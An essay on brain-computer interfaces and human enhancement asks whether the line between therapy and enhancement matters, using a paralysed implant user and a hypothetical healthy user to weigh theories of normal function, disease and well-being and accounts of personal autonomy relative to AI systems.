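# Human Enhancement, Human Autonomy and AI Control: Does the Line Between Therapy and Enhancement Matter?

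## The question and the background it needs

Human enhancement is the use of technology to improve people's functioning beyond what health requires, or to give them a capacity people do not normally have. Therapy restores or maintains health. People have long disagreed about whether enhancement is a good idea, and AI has given the dispute a new form. Some writers argue that people must enhance their bodies and minds to keep control of their lives as AI systems grow more capable. Others argue that enhancement would hand control to AI systems, or to the companies that run them. Much of this dispute concerns the brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that connects a brain directly to a computer. Doctors are testing BCIs to help people with paralysis, and several companies hope to offer some version of them to healthy people.

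### One device, two users

Casey Harrell has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that attacks the nerve cells behind voluntary movement. He is paralysed, and only practised interpreters can follow his speech. In 2023 surgeons placed four 64-electrode arrays in the region of his brain that controls the muscles used for speech. When he tries to speak, software turns that region's activity into words on a screen, and when he imagines moving his hand, a cursor moves. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* that he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present, communicated at an average of 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job. His interpreters and a head-operated mouse had given him between six and seven words a minute. Harrell recalls in *Living life through a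 brain-computer interface* that the speech decoder was "only half of the puzzle" because he also needed a mouse to work independently.

We can imagine giving the same device to a healthy woman who spends her working day directing an AI system and finds that typing slows her down. At 56 words a minute, Harrell's device would hardly beat her keyboard, so we will assume a faster version that passes her instructions to the AI system as quickly as she can form them.

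Has each of them gained or lost control over their life? And if they have lost some, who or what has it now?

Harrell has clearly benefited from the system, which lets him talk to his family and run his own computer. But he relies on many other people and a language model to use it. Care partners spend about 20 minutes a day connecting the hardware and starting the software. Researchers update the decoder, and some of their updates changed how well it worked. The language model determines which words appear on the screen. The trial's regulatory terms also affected his independence. For the first nine months, they required a research assistant in the room, and Harrell used the system two to four times a week, for 3.7 hours a day on average. After the terms changed, he used it almost every day, for 9.5 hours on average.

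A healthy user could already write, speak and work before the operation, so the implant makes her faster but restores no lost ability. Her intentions now pass through software that someone else owns, where before she used her fingers and a keyboard. If the AI system also completes her instructions, some of what goes out under her name will be the system's prediction of what she wanted. But the added speed may let her keep control of work that would otherwise move too fast for her to follow, while a colleague without the implant approves whatever the AI system produces because there is no time to do anything else.

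### How the device works

Michigan Public's *Click, speak, move* (2025) describes the three parts of a BCI: sensors that pick up brain activity, a processor that works out what the signals mean, and a machine outside the body, such as a computer or a prosthetic hand, that acts on the result. The implants that help paralysed people communicate pick up attempts to move a limb or say a word, from a small patch of brain, rather than reading thoughts in general. A thousand electrodes capture enough to move a cursor, though they capture at most 0.001% of the brain according to *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), a post by Aleph, a company with a rival technology to promote.

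Sensors differ mainly in how far into the head they go. Tu's (2026) safety review, *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, distinguishes three kinds of implanted electrode: those that penetrate the cortex (the brain's outer layer), as Harrell's do, those that lie on its surface, and those that sit in a vein. Other sensors stay outside the head. The most common, electroencephalography (EEG), needs no surgery but gives a blurred picture of brain activity.

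All of this is read-out, the recording of brain activity. In write-in, the device stimulates the brain to change its activity. The difference matters for control because Harrell can see and correct a sentence that a read-out device gets wrong, but a write-in device acts on the brain he would use to notice a mistake. One implant can do both. Alexander, in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, describes a stroke patient whose implant, from the company CorTec, stimulates his brain to help him recover movement and also lets him control a computer. CorTec's chief executive believes it is the first such case.

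Stimulators have traditionally run "open-loop", at settings that a clinician fixes in advance. A closed-loop device records brain activity and adjusts its own stimulation in response, without waiting for the user. Lu and Miao (2026), in *Closed-loop neuromodulation*, divide this cycle into sensing, decoding and stimulation. In an epilepsy implant, for example, electrodes monitor the brain for the electrical pattern that comes before a seizure. When the signal crosses a threshold, the device sends brief pulses to the spot where the seizure starts. The cycle takes roughly 100 to 500 milliseconds, which is too fast for anyone to approve a pulse, and a device that waited for approval would respond too late.

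AI does several jobs in these machines, the most basic of which is decoding. In Harrell's system, a neural network turns the electrode signals into probabilities for each of the sounds of English, updated every 80 milliseconds. Language models then complete what he intended to say by picking the most likely string of words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. This makes a faint signal usable, but it also turns many errors into passable English. For example, the system produced the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which Harrell marked as only "mostly correct", and someone who received it in an email could not tell which part was his.

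Harrell therefore rates each sentence and can correct it, using his gaze or the cursor. Card and colleagues report that 53.3% of 183,060 sentences were right the first time and that he corrected 12.9%. He rated another 26.1% mostly correct. Older spelling systems left more of the choice to the user. In the systems that *Towards Predictive Communication* reviews, a person selected the first few letters of a word and then chose the word from a list the software offered.

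OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), which announces a stake in a company that develops brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), gives AI a larger role. AI is meant to "interpret intent" and work reliably from "limited and noisy signals". The model has to supply more of the message when the signal is noisier.

AI has played a smaller part in the last job, choosing the stimulation, than talk of smart implants suggests. The closed-loop brain stimulators that Lu and Miao tabulate usually use a fairly simple rule, such as a threshold, to determine when to send a pulse. Machine learning is becoming more common in decoding, and researchers have used neural networks to tune stimulation in computer models of Parkinson's disease. Lu and Miao see the opacity of many machine-learning models as a concern for clinics, since doctors need to understand why a device acted as it did.

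A brain implant's performance depends on the user's practice as well as on its software. Mass General Brigham's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people* describes an implant with which two paralysed people typed on a standard keyboard layout by attempting finger movements. One of them, a man with a spinal cord injury, went from 30–40 characters a minute to 110 as he practised. According to *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*, the decoder's design stayed the same and its accuracy held steady while his speed increased.

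### Who has one in late 2026

Very few people have an implant like Harrell's. Will Biederman, who developed the chip in the first implants made by Elon Musk's company Neuralink, puts the number at "around one hundred" in Constantin (2026), *‘The pieces are finally in place’*. Biederman now runs a competitor that avoids surgery, so he has some reason to stress how small the figure is, but Neuralink's own count is consistent with it. According to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, the company said in November 2026 that it had worked with more than 30 participants. The implant is still experimental, but Neuralink also said that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared the company to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial whose results can support a request to sell a device.

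Seven of Neuralink's participants are patients in Britain. Their hospital says they have gained "independence, agency, and connection" (NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre, *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*). Isaacs-Thomas (2026) reports in *ICYMI* that China is the first country to allow a BCI onto the market. The coin-sized device, NEO, has electrodes that rest on the membrane around the brain. It helps people partially paralysed by a neck injury to grasp objects.

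More people already live with closed-loop stimulators, which act on the brain automatically, than with implants that type for them. Lu and Miao cite results from 324 people with just one of these stimulators, an epilepsy implant that American regulators have approved.

These users are patients. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists current studies for people with paralysis or severe speech impairment, and a planned one for people with severe vision impairment. The healthy user appears in company plans:

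- Merge Labs, the company in which OpenAI invested, counts OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among its founders. OpenAI expects BCIs to let "anyone" interact with AI.
- Bridge Neurotech, Biederman's company, plans a wearable device that reads the brain with ultrasound through the skull. Its first human study is enrolling healthy adults, who do simple tasks while the device measures their brain activity.
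- Aleph also works with ultrasound, and is aiming at a "general-purpose mind interface".
- Subsense wants people to inhale nanoparticles that a magnetic cap would then use to read neurons or stimulate them. It has got as far as mice, and intends to offer medical uses first and a consumer product later, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*.

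Bridge, Aleph and Subsense all avoid opening the skull, which makes sense when the customer has no illness to weigh against the surgery.

People sometimes describe the same patient as a case of both therapy and enhancement. Noland Arbaugh, paralysed from the neck down since 2016, received Neuralink's first implant in January 2024. Before it, he felt that he used up his family's resources and gave nothing back; he has since said that he found work through the device. Described this way, the implant helped him recover something he had lost. Yet Vance, in *The Merge*, also presents Arbaugh as the start of a new era, with AI "fused right into his brain". This overstates what the implant does. It sends his intended movements to a computer, and he reaches any chatbot through that computer, as other users do.

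Vance's theme, the merging of human and machine, appeals to transhumanists, who hold that people should be free, or encouraged, to use technology to exceed present human limits. Ray Kurzweil, an AI pioneer who became an adviser to Subsense in September 2026, said at the announcement that "the whole point of humans is to go to greater frontiers". He described the smartphone as a barrier that slows people's access to AI. Bioconservatives oppose enhancement, or would tightly limit it, to protect human nature, dignity or existing forms of life. The line between therapy and enhancement matters a lot to them, since a bioconservative can welcome Harrell's implant and object to the healthy woman's. People in both groups can differ in their views on AI. A transhumanist may dread an implant that a single company controls, and a bioconservative may fear AI systems more than implants.

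### Two comparisons

To ask whether a user has lost control is to ask either of two things, and people often run them together.

One comparison is with the user's own past. Personal autonomy is a person's capacity to govern their life by reasons and values they accept as their own, and augmentation may leave someone with more or less of it than they had before. The other comparison is with AI systems. A person's relative autonomy is the extent to which their own choices, rather than the outputs of those systems, determine what happens in their life.

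The answers can differ for the same person at the same moment. Harrell directs far more of his day than he did with the head mouse, but back then he picked every letter himself, and now a language model has a part in every sentence. The model takes away a little of his control if it sometimes makes a choice for him and he lets it pass because correcting it is tiring, but not if it only carries out choices he has already made.

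The healthy woman could instead have less autonomy than before but more than her colleagues. Suppose the implant ties her to one supplier and leaves her worse at working without it, so that she governs less of her life than she did five years ago. If AI systems have meanwhile taken over most of the decisions in her field, she may still have more control over what happens to her than colleagues who declined the operation. Relative autonomy can also fall without any change in the person, because AI systems improve and other people hand them more decisions. The case for augmenting healthy people to keep up with AI rests on that possibility, so showing that implants make people dependent does not by itself answer it. But a device that lets someone keep pace with AI might still leave them less free than they used to be.

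The comparison with the past needs a baseline, and for someone who is ill there are two. Harrell has gained enormously compared with the year before his surgery, but compared with the years before ALS, he has lost a great deal that no BCI has given back. Devices that write to the brain raise a further difficulty. Gordon and Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, conclude that implants for enhancement raise questions about who we are and ought to be, beyond the practical pros and cons. If an implant changed what its user cared about, she might endorse a life after the operation that she would have refused before it. Whether she had become more autonomous would then depend on which set of values one used to judge.

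The comparison with AI systems is also difficult because it requires a way to tell a person's choice from a model's output when both appear in the same sentence, as they already do on Harrell's screen.

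## How therapy is told apart from enhancement

A bioconservative who welcomes Casey Harrell's implant but objects to the healthy woman's needs a way to tell the two cases apart. Harrell and the woman have much the same device but use it differently, so the bioconservative has to distinguish the cases by use.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), whether any medical technology counts as an enhancement depends on how it is used. A surgeon who strengthens a cyclist's ankle is treating her if she has injured it, and enhancing her if the ankle is sound and she wants to win more races. Developers can therefore nearly always bring a product to market as a treatment for some illness. A drug that improves memory would probably win approval for patients with neurological disease, and then people with ordinary age-related memory loss would ask their doctors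 for it. American doctors can legally prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved purpose, so a ban on developing enhancements would prevent very little. Occasionally a technology is tried as an enhancement first. Researchers tested one kind of non-invasive brain stimulation on healthy people, to see whether it made them more creative, before using it on patients.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that using the same technology for therapy and enhancement does not make them the same thing, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts. People may still have good reason to judge the two uses differently.

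The distinction between therapy and enhancement raises a moral question, whether there is good reason to treat the two differently, and a descriptive one, whether anyone can say where therapy stops. Answering one does not settle the other. The line between childhood and adulthood, for example, is blurred but matters a great deal, while the line between left-handed and right-handed people is fairly clear but hardly ever matters.

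The descriptive question is difficult because therapy also improves people, so "enhancement" cannot simply mean "improvement". Someone who takes corticosteroids for an allergy breathes better afterwards, but only as well as healthy people do. A definition of enhancement needs some account of health, or at least of medicine, to explain why this is therapy.

### What the medical profession accepts

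One approach classifies an intervention as therapy if the medical profession's standards of care endorse it, and as enhancement if the profession regards it as outside its role. Insurers already use a similar distinction when they pay for "medically necessary" procedures and refuse "elective" ones.

The best argument for letting doctors decide where therapy ends and enhancement begins is that they have a near-monopoly on prescribing and administering biotechnology, as the President's Council on Bioethics pointed out in *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report for President George W. Bush. If doctors agree that their job is to heal the sick and that Botox is a sideline, that limits what anyone can do with the technology. A firm view of what medicine is for also gives a doctor grounds to criticise colleagues who stray from it.

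Doctors do not agree on what medicine is for, and much of what they already do is not healing. *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* (Bostrom and Roache, 2008) lists contraception, obstetrics, fertility treatment and cosmetic dentistry among the ordinary work of medicine. The scope of medicine also grows as troubles that people once took to a priest or a friend become matters for a doctor, a process sociologists call "medicalisation". Some libertarians count as therapy anything that a patient wants and a doctor is willing to provide.

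If surgeons began putting BCIs into healthy office workers and their professional societies approved, the healthy woman's operation would become therapy under this account, even though nothing about her or the device had changed. The account is a fair description of medical opinion, but doctors can't use it to decide whether that opinion should change.

### Normal function

Christopher Boorse, a philosopher of medicine, looked for a biological standard that would not depend on doctors' opinions. In his view, a body is healthy when its parts contribute to survival and reproduction as much as is typical for members of the species of the same age and sex. An 80-year-old who cannot sprint is not ill, since hardly anyone that age can. By this standard, therapy brings a person back towards the typical level, and enhancement takes them past it.

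The philosopher Norman Daniels used this idea to work out what a society owes its members. In *Normal Functioning and the Treatment-Enhancement Distinction* (2000), he separates services that prevent, cure or relieve diseases and disabilities from those that improve a condition we regard as normal. His argument extends John Rawls's theory of justice, as *Normal Functioning and the Treatment/Enhancement Distinction* (2014) recounts. Disease narrows the range of lives open to a person, so a society that owes people a fair share of opportunity owes them health care. That duty ends once they function normally again.

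This makes the line quite a sensible way to decide who has a claim on other people's help. Harrell's paralysis shut him out of most work and most conversation, so he has a claim. The healthy woman already has the opportunities that her talents would normally bring her, so she has no such claim, though the argument does not rule out her buying an implant with her own money. Doctors can also measure success against this standard, using physiology to find the normal range and a patient's history to find where in that range the patient used to be.

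Vaccines are the main difficulty. Someone who gets a measles vaccine has no lost function to restore, and gains a resistance that an unvaccinated person of the same age and sex lacks. Under a strict reading of the account, vaccination is therefore an enhancement, yet almost everyone thinks medicine should provide it. A defender might reply that immunity is a normal state for a human body, since people who recover from an infection often become immune too. But the vaccine gives immunity to people who have never been ill.

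Capacities that vary widely between people raise a different problem for the distinction. Bostrom and Roache imagine a woman whose cognitive capacity falls from two standard deviations above average to one because of a neurological disease. On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, she drops from 130 to 115. A cure that returns her to 130 is therapy, even though she was cleverer than most people throughout. Raising the IQ of a man with no disease from 70 to 85 is an enhancement, and he ends up 30 points below the woman's lowest score. Bostrom and Roache find it hard to see what ethical significance the two labels have here.

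Defenders of normal function could reply that 70 is too low to count as normal. They would then have to pick a cut-off, and two standard deviations below the average is a statistical convention with no obvious medical meaning. They could also judge each person against that person's own natural level. This explains why the woman deserves her cure, but it would give the man nothing, because his natural level is 70.

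Age makes the distinction harder to draw. A treatment that gives a man of 80 the eyesight and stamina he had at 20 is an enhancement if we compare him with other men of 80, but a restoration if we compare him with his younger self. Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, an essay against enhancement, makes a similar point about drugs that would reverse the memory loss of ordinary ageing. Such drugs would cure no disease, but they would restore something the person once had.

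The idea of normal function may still be useful. Danaher, in *Enhancement*, concedes that the normal range is hard to define, but observes that some changes would take people so far beyond it that "enhancement" would be the only word that fits. A person who could think at a high level for several days without sleep would be enhanced, wherever the range ends. But most disputed cases are much closer to the edge of the range.

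### A disease that a doctor can diagnose

A simpler test is whether the patient has a diagnosable disease or disability. Treating one is therapy, while intervening in healthy systems or traits is enhancement. Many doctors think in roughly this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that specialists in children's hormones use the saying "If it ain't broke, don't fix it" to discourage giving growth hormone to healthy children.

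The test also counts vaccines as therapy, because it classifies an intervention by the problem it addresses, regardless of how far above normal the body ends up. A measles vaccine is therapy because it protects against measles. A genetic treatment that protected muscles against a predictable disease would count too, even if it left them tougher than any natural muscle.

Once prevention counts as therapy, though, it is hard to exclude many enhancements. Ageing raises the risk of cancer, heart disease and most other causes of death, so a drug that slowed ageing would help prevent them and would count as therapy even for a healthy 25-year-old.

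The main objection is that people can invent diagnoses. Cosmetic surgeons justify some of their work as relief for diagnosable psychological suffering, and insurers encourage people to find a diagnosis by requiring one before they pay. Psychiatry is especially vulnerable to this problem. The President's Council on Bioethics asks how extreme shyness differs from social anxiety disorder, and adds that the World Health Organization defines health as "a state of complete physical, mental and social well-being". Under that definition, almost any successful enhancement would count as health care. A stricter theory of disease would prevent this, but theories of disease are as contentious as the distinction between therapy and enhancement.

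### Two short boys

Growth hormone shows how the distinction works in practice. In The New Atlantis' *Human Growth Hormone and the Measure of Man*, Dov Fox describes two imaginary nine-year-olds, Nate and Carl, adapted from a 1990 article by David Allen and Norman Fost. Both boys are three standard deviations shorter than the average for their age, as fewer than one boy in 700 is, and both will probably grow to five feet. Nate is short because a brain tumour stops him from having enough growth hormone. Carl makes plenty of the hormone and is short because his parents are.

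Nate has a disease and Carl does not, so under the diagnostic test the hormone counts as therapy for Nate and enhancement for Carl. The normal-function test gives the same answer, as long as its defenders distinguish an unusual result from a faulty process. Carl's height is very rare, but his body is growing as a healthy body with his genes would.

Many people find this unfair. Other children will tease both boys, neither boy chose his height, and the injections would add a few inches to either. Fox quotes *From Chance to Choice*, a book by Buchanan, Daniels and two co-authors, on what is "morally arbitrary" about helping people disadvantaged by disease while ignoring those disadvantaged by normal traits. The book still offers a "limited" defence of the line, based on normal function and equal opportunity. The article *Equality and the Treatment-Enhancement Distinction* finds a tension in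 that defence and concludes that neither of its two reasons is good enough.

Doctors and regulators extended the use of human growth hormone to healthy children without waiting for philosophers to settle how therapy differs from enhancement. In the 1950s the hormone came from the glands of dead people and was so scarce that only children who could not make their own received it. Genetic engineering ended the shortage in the mid-1980s. Some doctors then began to prescribe the hormone for healthy short children, and by 1996, according to Sandel, such unapproved use made up 40% of prescriptions. In July 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the drug company Eli Lilly to market it for healthy children more than 2.25 standard deviations below the average height for their age and sex, or roughly the shortest 1%. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan objected that "We will start to treat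 the normal as a disease" (quoted in *Going to Great Lengths*, The New York Times Magazine, 2003).

Fox's account of the FDA's reasoning supports this. The agency took shortness from any cause as evidence that something had gone wrong in the system that produces height. Yet its threshold corresponded to a projected adult height of five feet three for boys and four feet eleven for girls. The threshold marks how short someone is compared with others of the same sex. It can hardly mark the point where height becomes a physical handicap, because men and women climb the same stairs and reach for the same shelves. There will always be a shortest 1%, however many children take the hormone.

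The decision changed only the official view of Carl's body, but that was enough to turn his injections from enhancement into therapy. The same could happen with BCIs. If doctors came to recognise the inability to keep pace with AI systems at work as a disorder, the healthy woman and most of her colleagues would qualify for treatment.

Fox still thinks that it is right to treat Nate and wrong to treat Carl. Nate has a stronger medical claim, because his deficiency can harm his kidneys, blood pressure and sexual development as well as limit his height. The hormone also replaces what the tumour took from him and lets him grow as he would have without it, whereas Carl would be getting extra hormone on top of a full supply. But if the parents want the injections only to spare their son from teasing, Carl's parents have as strong a reason as Nate's. To refuse Carl, one has to argue that the treatment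 would harm him or other people. Fox argues that the injections could leave Carl feeling that his parents find him defective. That worry would be just as serious without the distinction between therapy and enhancement.

### When a treatment overshoots

Assistive devices raise the opposite problem. Everyone agrees that the person has a disability, and the question is whether a device that does more than replace what is missing counts as therapy or enhancement.

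A powered wheelchair can keep going long after someone walking would have to sit down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether designers should therefore make wheelchairs slow down and stop at the distance where people on foot tire. That would be ridiculous, but it is hard to see why they shouldn't if normal function is the upper limit of what medicine should provide. Disabled critics and their allies object more broadly that medicine is too attached to making people typical, when people can live well in many different ways.

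Under the disease test, a wheelchair counts as therapy because it responds to a disability. But the test sets no upper limit on the ability a therapy can provide, so an artificial arm that could lift a car would count as therapy for someone who had lost an arm and as enhancement for someone who had not.

Minerva and Giubilini (2018), in *From assistive to enhancing technology*, expect assistive devices to exceed natural human limits soon, and argue that this is morally acceptable and even desirable. This is easy to accept for a wheelchair, since its extra range harms nobody. But a much stronger prosthetic arm could hurt people, or could push able-bodied workers to want one too, and then the user's disability would not be enough to justify it.

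Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, deal with such cases by allowing an intervention to be both therapy and enhancement. They define an enhancement as a technological intervention that improves some aspect of a person's functioning beyond the normal or gives the person a capability that normal humans lack. Therapies that do this are therapeutic enhancements. COVID-19 vaccines, for example, protect health by giving people an immunity they would not otherwise have. Hirsch (2025), in *Well-being and enhancement*, gives the example of laser eye surgery, which can correct short sight and leave the patient with better than normal vision.

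Erler and Müller suggest that the BCIs paralysed people use are also therapeutic enhancements. These BCIs are meant to restore an ordinary ability, such as using a computer, but they do it by giving people a capacity that no one has naturally, controlling a machine by thought. Harrell's implant would then be a therapeutic enhancement, even though he still communicates more slowly than most people talk. This stretches the category a little, because if providing a capacity no one has naturally is enough, wheelchairs and most other aids for disabled people are therapeutic enhancements too. The vaccine and the laser surgery are clearer examples, because they leave the patient better off than normal in some respect that matters to them.

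The category of therapeutic enhancement helps describe the two users. Harrell's ability to control a computer by thought makes up for something he lost, while the healthy woman's is what Erler and Müller would call a pure enhancement. The category is much less useful to someone who wants to permit therapy and forbid enhancement, because a therapeutic enhancement is both, so the rule would both permit and forbid it.

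### Enhancements and tools

The distinction between therapy and enhancement has so far depended on purpose. A second distinction, between enhancements and mere tools, matters when comparing an implant with an AI system on a screen.

On a common view, an enhancement changes how a person's own body or mind functions, while a tool produces the result and leaves the person as they were. Erler and Müller give the example of a calculator, which helps people get a multiplication right but doesn't make them better at mathematics. They suspect that most AI advisers of the near future will not count as enhancements on this view. So they propose a wider category, intellectual augmentation, which covers anything that improves a person's decisions or mental performance, whether or not it changes the person. A BCI that stimulated the brain to improve concentration would be both an enhancement and a form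 of augmentation, and one that merely told its user when she was getting distracted would still count as augmentation.

Some such restriction seems necessary. Bostrom and Roache give a series of examples that runs from laser eye surgery to contact lenses, glasses, software that enlarges the text on a screen, and finally a personal assistant who reads the paperwork. All of them help a person with poor sight to get things done. If they are all enhancements, then so is every technology, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. But anyone who draws a line somewhere in the series must explain why an intervention should be more troubling on one side than on the other.

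Using a device's location to tell enhancements from tools gives odd results. The healthy woman's electrodes are inside her skull, but if they only pass on her instructions, her memory, reasoning and attention work as they did before, and the implant resembles a very fast keyboard. It is still an enhancement by Erler and Müller's definition, because it gives her a new capability, but it looks more like a tool by the calculator test. An implant that sent signals into her brain and sharpened her concentration would be an enhancement by either standard.

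Leon Kass, who chaired the President's Council, doubts that putting a tool inside a person changes much. In *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, published in The New Atlantis, he writes that being able to use a calculator does not make him "a knower of arithmetic", and he asks whether chips that downloaded a physics textbook into his brain would make him a knower of physics. The contrast between enhancement and tool would also weaken if, as the extended mind thesis holds, a reliable external aid could itself be part of a person's mind.

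### A definition without the line

Julian Savulescu, Guy Kahane and Anders Sandberg avoid most of these puzzles by defining enhancement in terms of well-being rather than normality. On their welfarist definition, an enhancement is any change in a person's biology or psychology that raises their chances of leading a good life in their circumstances, whether or not they were ill. Most medical treatment therefore counts as enhancement, and disease counts as one kind of disadvantage among others.

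An enhancement does not have to increase anything. *When is diminishment a form of enhancement?* (Earp, Sandberg and colleagues, 2014) describes people who might do better with less of some capacity, such as a soldier whose memories of war are unbearably vivid, or a woman who cannot stop loving a man who beats her. A drug that weakened the memory or the attachment could be an enhancement, but it would count as the opposite if enhancement meant increasing some function.

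The hard cases become easy to classify, at least in theory. The vaccine is an enhancement because people live better without measles. The hormone enhances Nate, and also Carl if being taller improves his life. No one needs to find the normal range for walking before deciding whether the wheelchair is an enhancement.

A welfarist has to find out whether a change makes someone's life go better, which can be as hard as defining disease. Hirsch objects that the welfarist definition comes without an adequate account of well-being. A nose operation may improve one patient's life and do nothing for another's, so whether cosmetic surgery is an enhancement depends on the patient. Danaher objects that the definition blurs the difference between giving antidepressants to a depressed person and raising someone above the normal, and that it counts almost anything that leaves us slightly better off as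 an enhancement. Azevedo (2016) argues that one can care about well-being and still distinguish therapy from enhancement, and that some welfarist accounts contain a hidden ambiguity.

The vagueness about well-being can make it unclear whether an implant is an enhancement. Suppose the healthy woman's implant makes her happier and more successful but also leads her to make fewer of her own decisions. It has enhanced her if a good life is a happy one, but perhaps not if running one's own life is part of living well. We have to decide between these views before we can say whether the implant is an enhancement.

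Someone who accepts the welfarist definition doesn't have to permit every enhancement either, because a change might improve one person's life but be unfair to others. Hirsch thinks the account is more useful for giving reasons for and against particular interventions than for defining a class of them.

### Whether the line matters morally

Kass has little faith in the line between therapy and enhancement, although bioconservatives might seem to need it most. He calls the distinction a useful shorthand that is "inadequate to the moral analysis", and the Council's report repeats this judgment almost word for word. Taking a drug purely to satisfy a desire may be harmless, but restoring a 60-year-old man's body so that he could keep playing professional ice hockey might be a dubious use of medicine. Kass would rather ask directly what makes a use of biotechnology good or bad.

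Kass's answer restores much of the distinction's original purpose. When a doctor restores a patient's natural wholeness, Kass says, medicine acts as "servant and aid to nature's own powers of self-healing". Someone who tries to perfect the body, in his view, treats human nature as material to improve. He thinks that parts of this nature deserve protection because they are good, including the ordinary course of a life from youth to old age and the effort by which people come to do things well. His moral argument therefore depends on a view of what is good in human life, which the line between therapy and enhancement follows only roughly.

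Sandel relies more heavily on the line between therapy and enhancement. He argues that people's talents are not wholly their own doing, and that someone who appreciates this will be humbler about their talents and more willing to accept what they did not choose. Medicine is compatible with that attitude. Healing a sick child "does not override a child's natural capacities but permits them to flourish", and Sandel says the same of preventing illness, so his view allows vaccines. Enhancement, he thinks, expresses a drive to master nature, including one's own.

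A more familiar complaint is that enhancement makes people less responsible for what they do. In an earlier paper for the Council, *What's Wrong with Enhancement* (2002), Sandel illustrates this with an imagined baseball player whose implanted chips perfect the timing of every swing. Such a player "would not be an agent at all", and credit for the home runs would belong to the inventor. But Sandel thinks the greater danger is too much agency, the wish to have everything as one wants it.

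Kass has a good reply to this. Nature's gifts include smallpox, malaria and Alzheimer's disease, so we cannot decide whether to accept something just because it is given. We must already know which gifts are worth keeping. Kamm (2006), in *What Is and Is Not Wrong with Enhancement?*, also asks whether a desire for mastery really moves people to enhance themselves, and whether it could make enhancement impermissible if it did. The healthy woman, for example, wants the implant because her work is getting too fast for her. She may be anxious or ambitious, but she doesn't sound like someone bent on mastering nature. A patient who demanded a cure for every trace of illness might fit that description better.

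Bostrom and Roache reject the line between therapy and enhancement altogether. They point out that only people who give it moral weight have to define it. Transhumanists want enhancements for the same reasons everybody wants medicine, to protect and extend life, health and well-being, so borderline cases are not a problem for them. This is fair, but it does not prove that the line is impossible to define. Children grow up gradually, too, and we still have good reasons not to let six-year-olds vote.

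Another of their arguments is harder to answer. Even someone with a perfectly clear definition of enhancement would have to show why an enhancement has a different moral status from any other intervention that increases a person's capacities to the same degree. If coffee, a good night's sleep and an implant all made the healthy woman equally quick, an objection to the implant would have to name something it does that the others don't. The implant could cause a brain haemorrhage, or belong to a company that can switch it off. These are serious objections, but they apply to Harrell's implant too.

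Daniels has a limited answer, because he uses the line only to work out what people owe one another. Someone can believe that society should pay for Harrell's implant and not for the healthy woman's without thinking that hers is wrong. Hirsch finds the line a poor guide even for this purpose. Health systems leave some treatments for real diseases unfunded because they cost too much or are too risky, and some pay for contraception, which cures no disease but gives women control over their bodies.

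Both camps can accept that Harrell has far more to gain than the healthy woman from taking the same risk of infection or brain damage. A transhumanist could advise her to wait for a safer device without thinking that enhancement is wrong. That advice would no longer hold if the surgery became safe, or if she couldn't do her job without an implant, but Kass and Sandel would object as much as before.

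## What it means to lose autonomy to an AI system

Harrell and the healthy woman could each lose some control over their lives to the software in their implants. Someone who only takes advice from an AI system on a screen could also lose some control to that system. To say when this has happened, we need an account of autonomy. Philosophers have several, and these can give opposite verdicts on the same person.

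### Defining autonomy

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), philosophers often set two kinds of condition for personal autonomy, or governing one's own life. Competency conditions concern abilities such as rational thought and self-control, which severe dementia can take away. Authenticity conditions concern whether the desires and values that motivate a person are really their own, which may not be true of a brainwashed recruit. Personal autonomy is broader than Immanuel Kant's "moral autonomy", the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself. It extends to every part of life, and on most accounts people can exercise it even when they behave badly.

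Autonomy can also vary from one part of life to another. A smoker who cannot quit may run the rest of her life well. So a person who loses autonomy to an AI system will usually lose only some of it, in particular parts of life, and remain an autonomous adult.

Autonomy differs from independence, the ability to manage without help. Harrell depends on other people every day to connect his implant, but he decides what to say with it. Richter (2026) warns in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* that a patient may take "autonomy" to mean independence when the researcher asking about it means self-determination, and that the two could then misunderstand each other without noticing.

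Sense of agency, the feeling that one starts and controls an action, is a separate concept. Cavalli's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* describes an experiment at Lund University in which people picked the face they found most attractive and the experimenters handed them a different one. Most didn't notice and went on to explain a choice they had never made. They felt that they had made it, so a user's feeling of control is weak evidence that she has it.

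Authenticity is only part of autonomy. A prisoner's values may be entirely her own, but she has little chance to live by them. Authenticity also doesn't require consistency. Richter mentions a person who sees good arguments against eating meat but is no less authentic for eating it anyway.

Having more options does not make someone more autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that governing oneself does not guarantee more options in the future. A monk who keeps his vows has few options but may govern his life closely, while someone who has 10,000 films to choose from and watches whatever the service plays next is hardly governing her evening.

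### When a desire is one's own

Harry Frankfurt's influential account of authenticity starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. An addict has a first-order desire for the drug, but he may also have a second-order desire to be free of that craving. In Frankfurt's view, people act freely when they are moved by the desire they want to be moved by. The unwilling addict is therefore unfree, while an addict who is happy with his craving acts freely even if he could never resist it. Gerald Dworkin similarly describes autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's preferences and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order values.

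Suppose a man watches short videos until two in the morning and wishes he didn't want to. He resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and he has lost some autonomy to the app. If he is content to be someone who does this, Frankfurt would say he has lost none.

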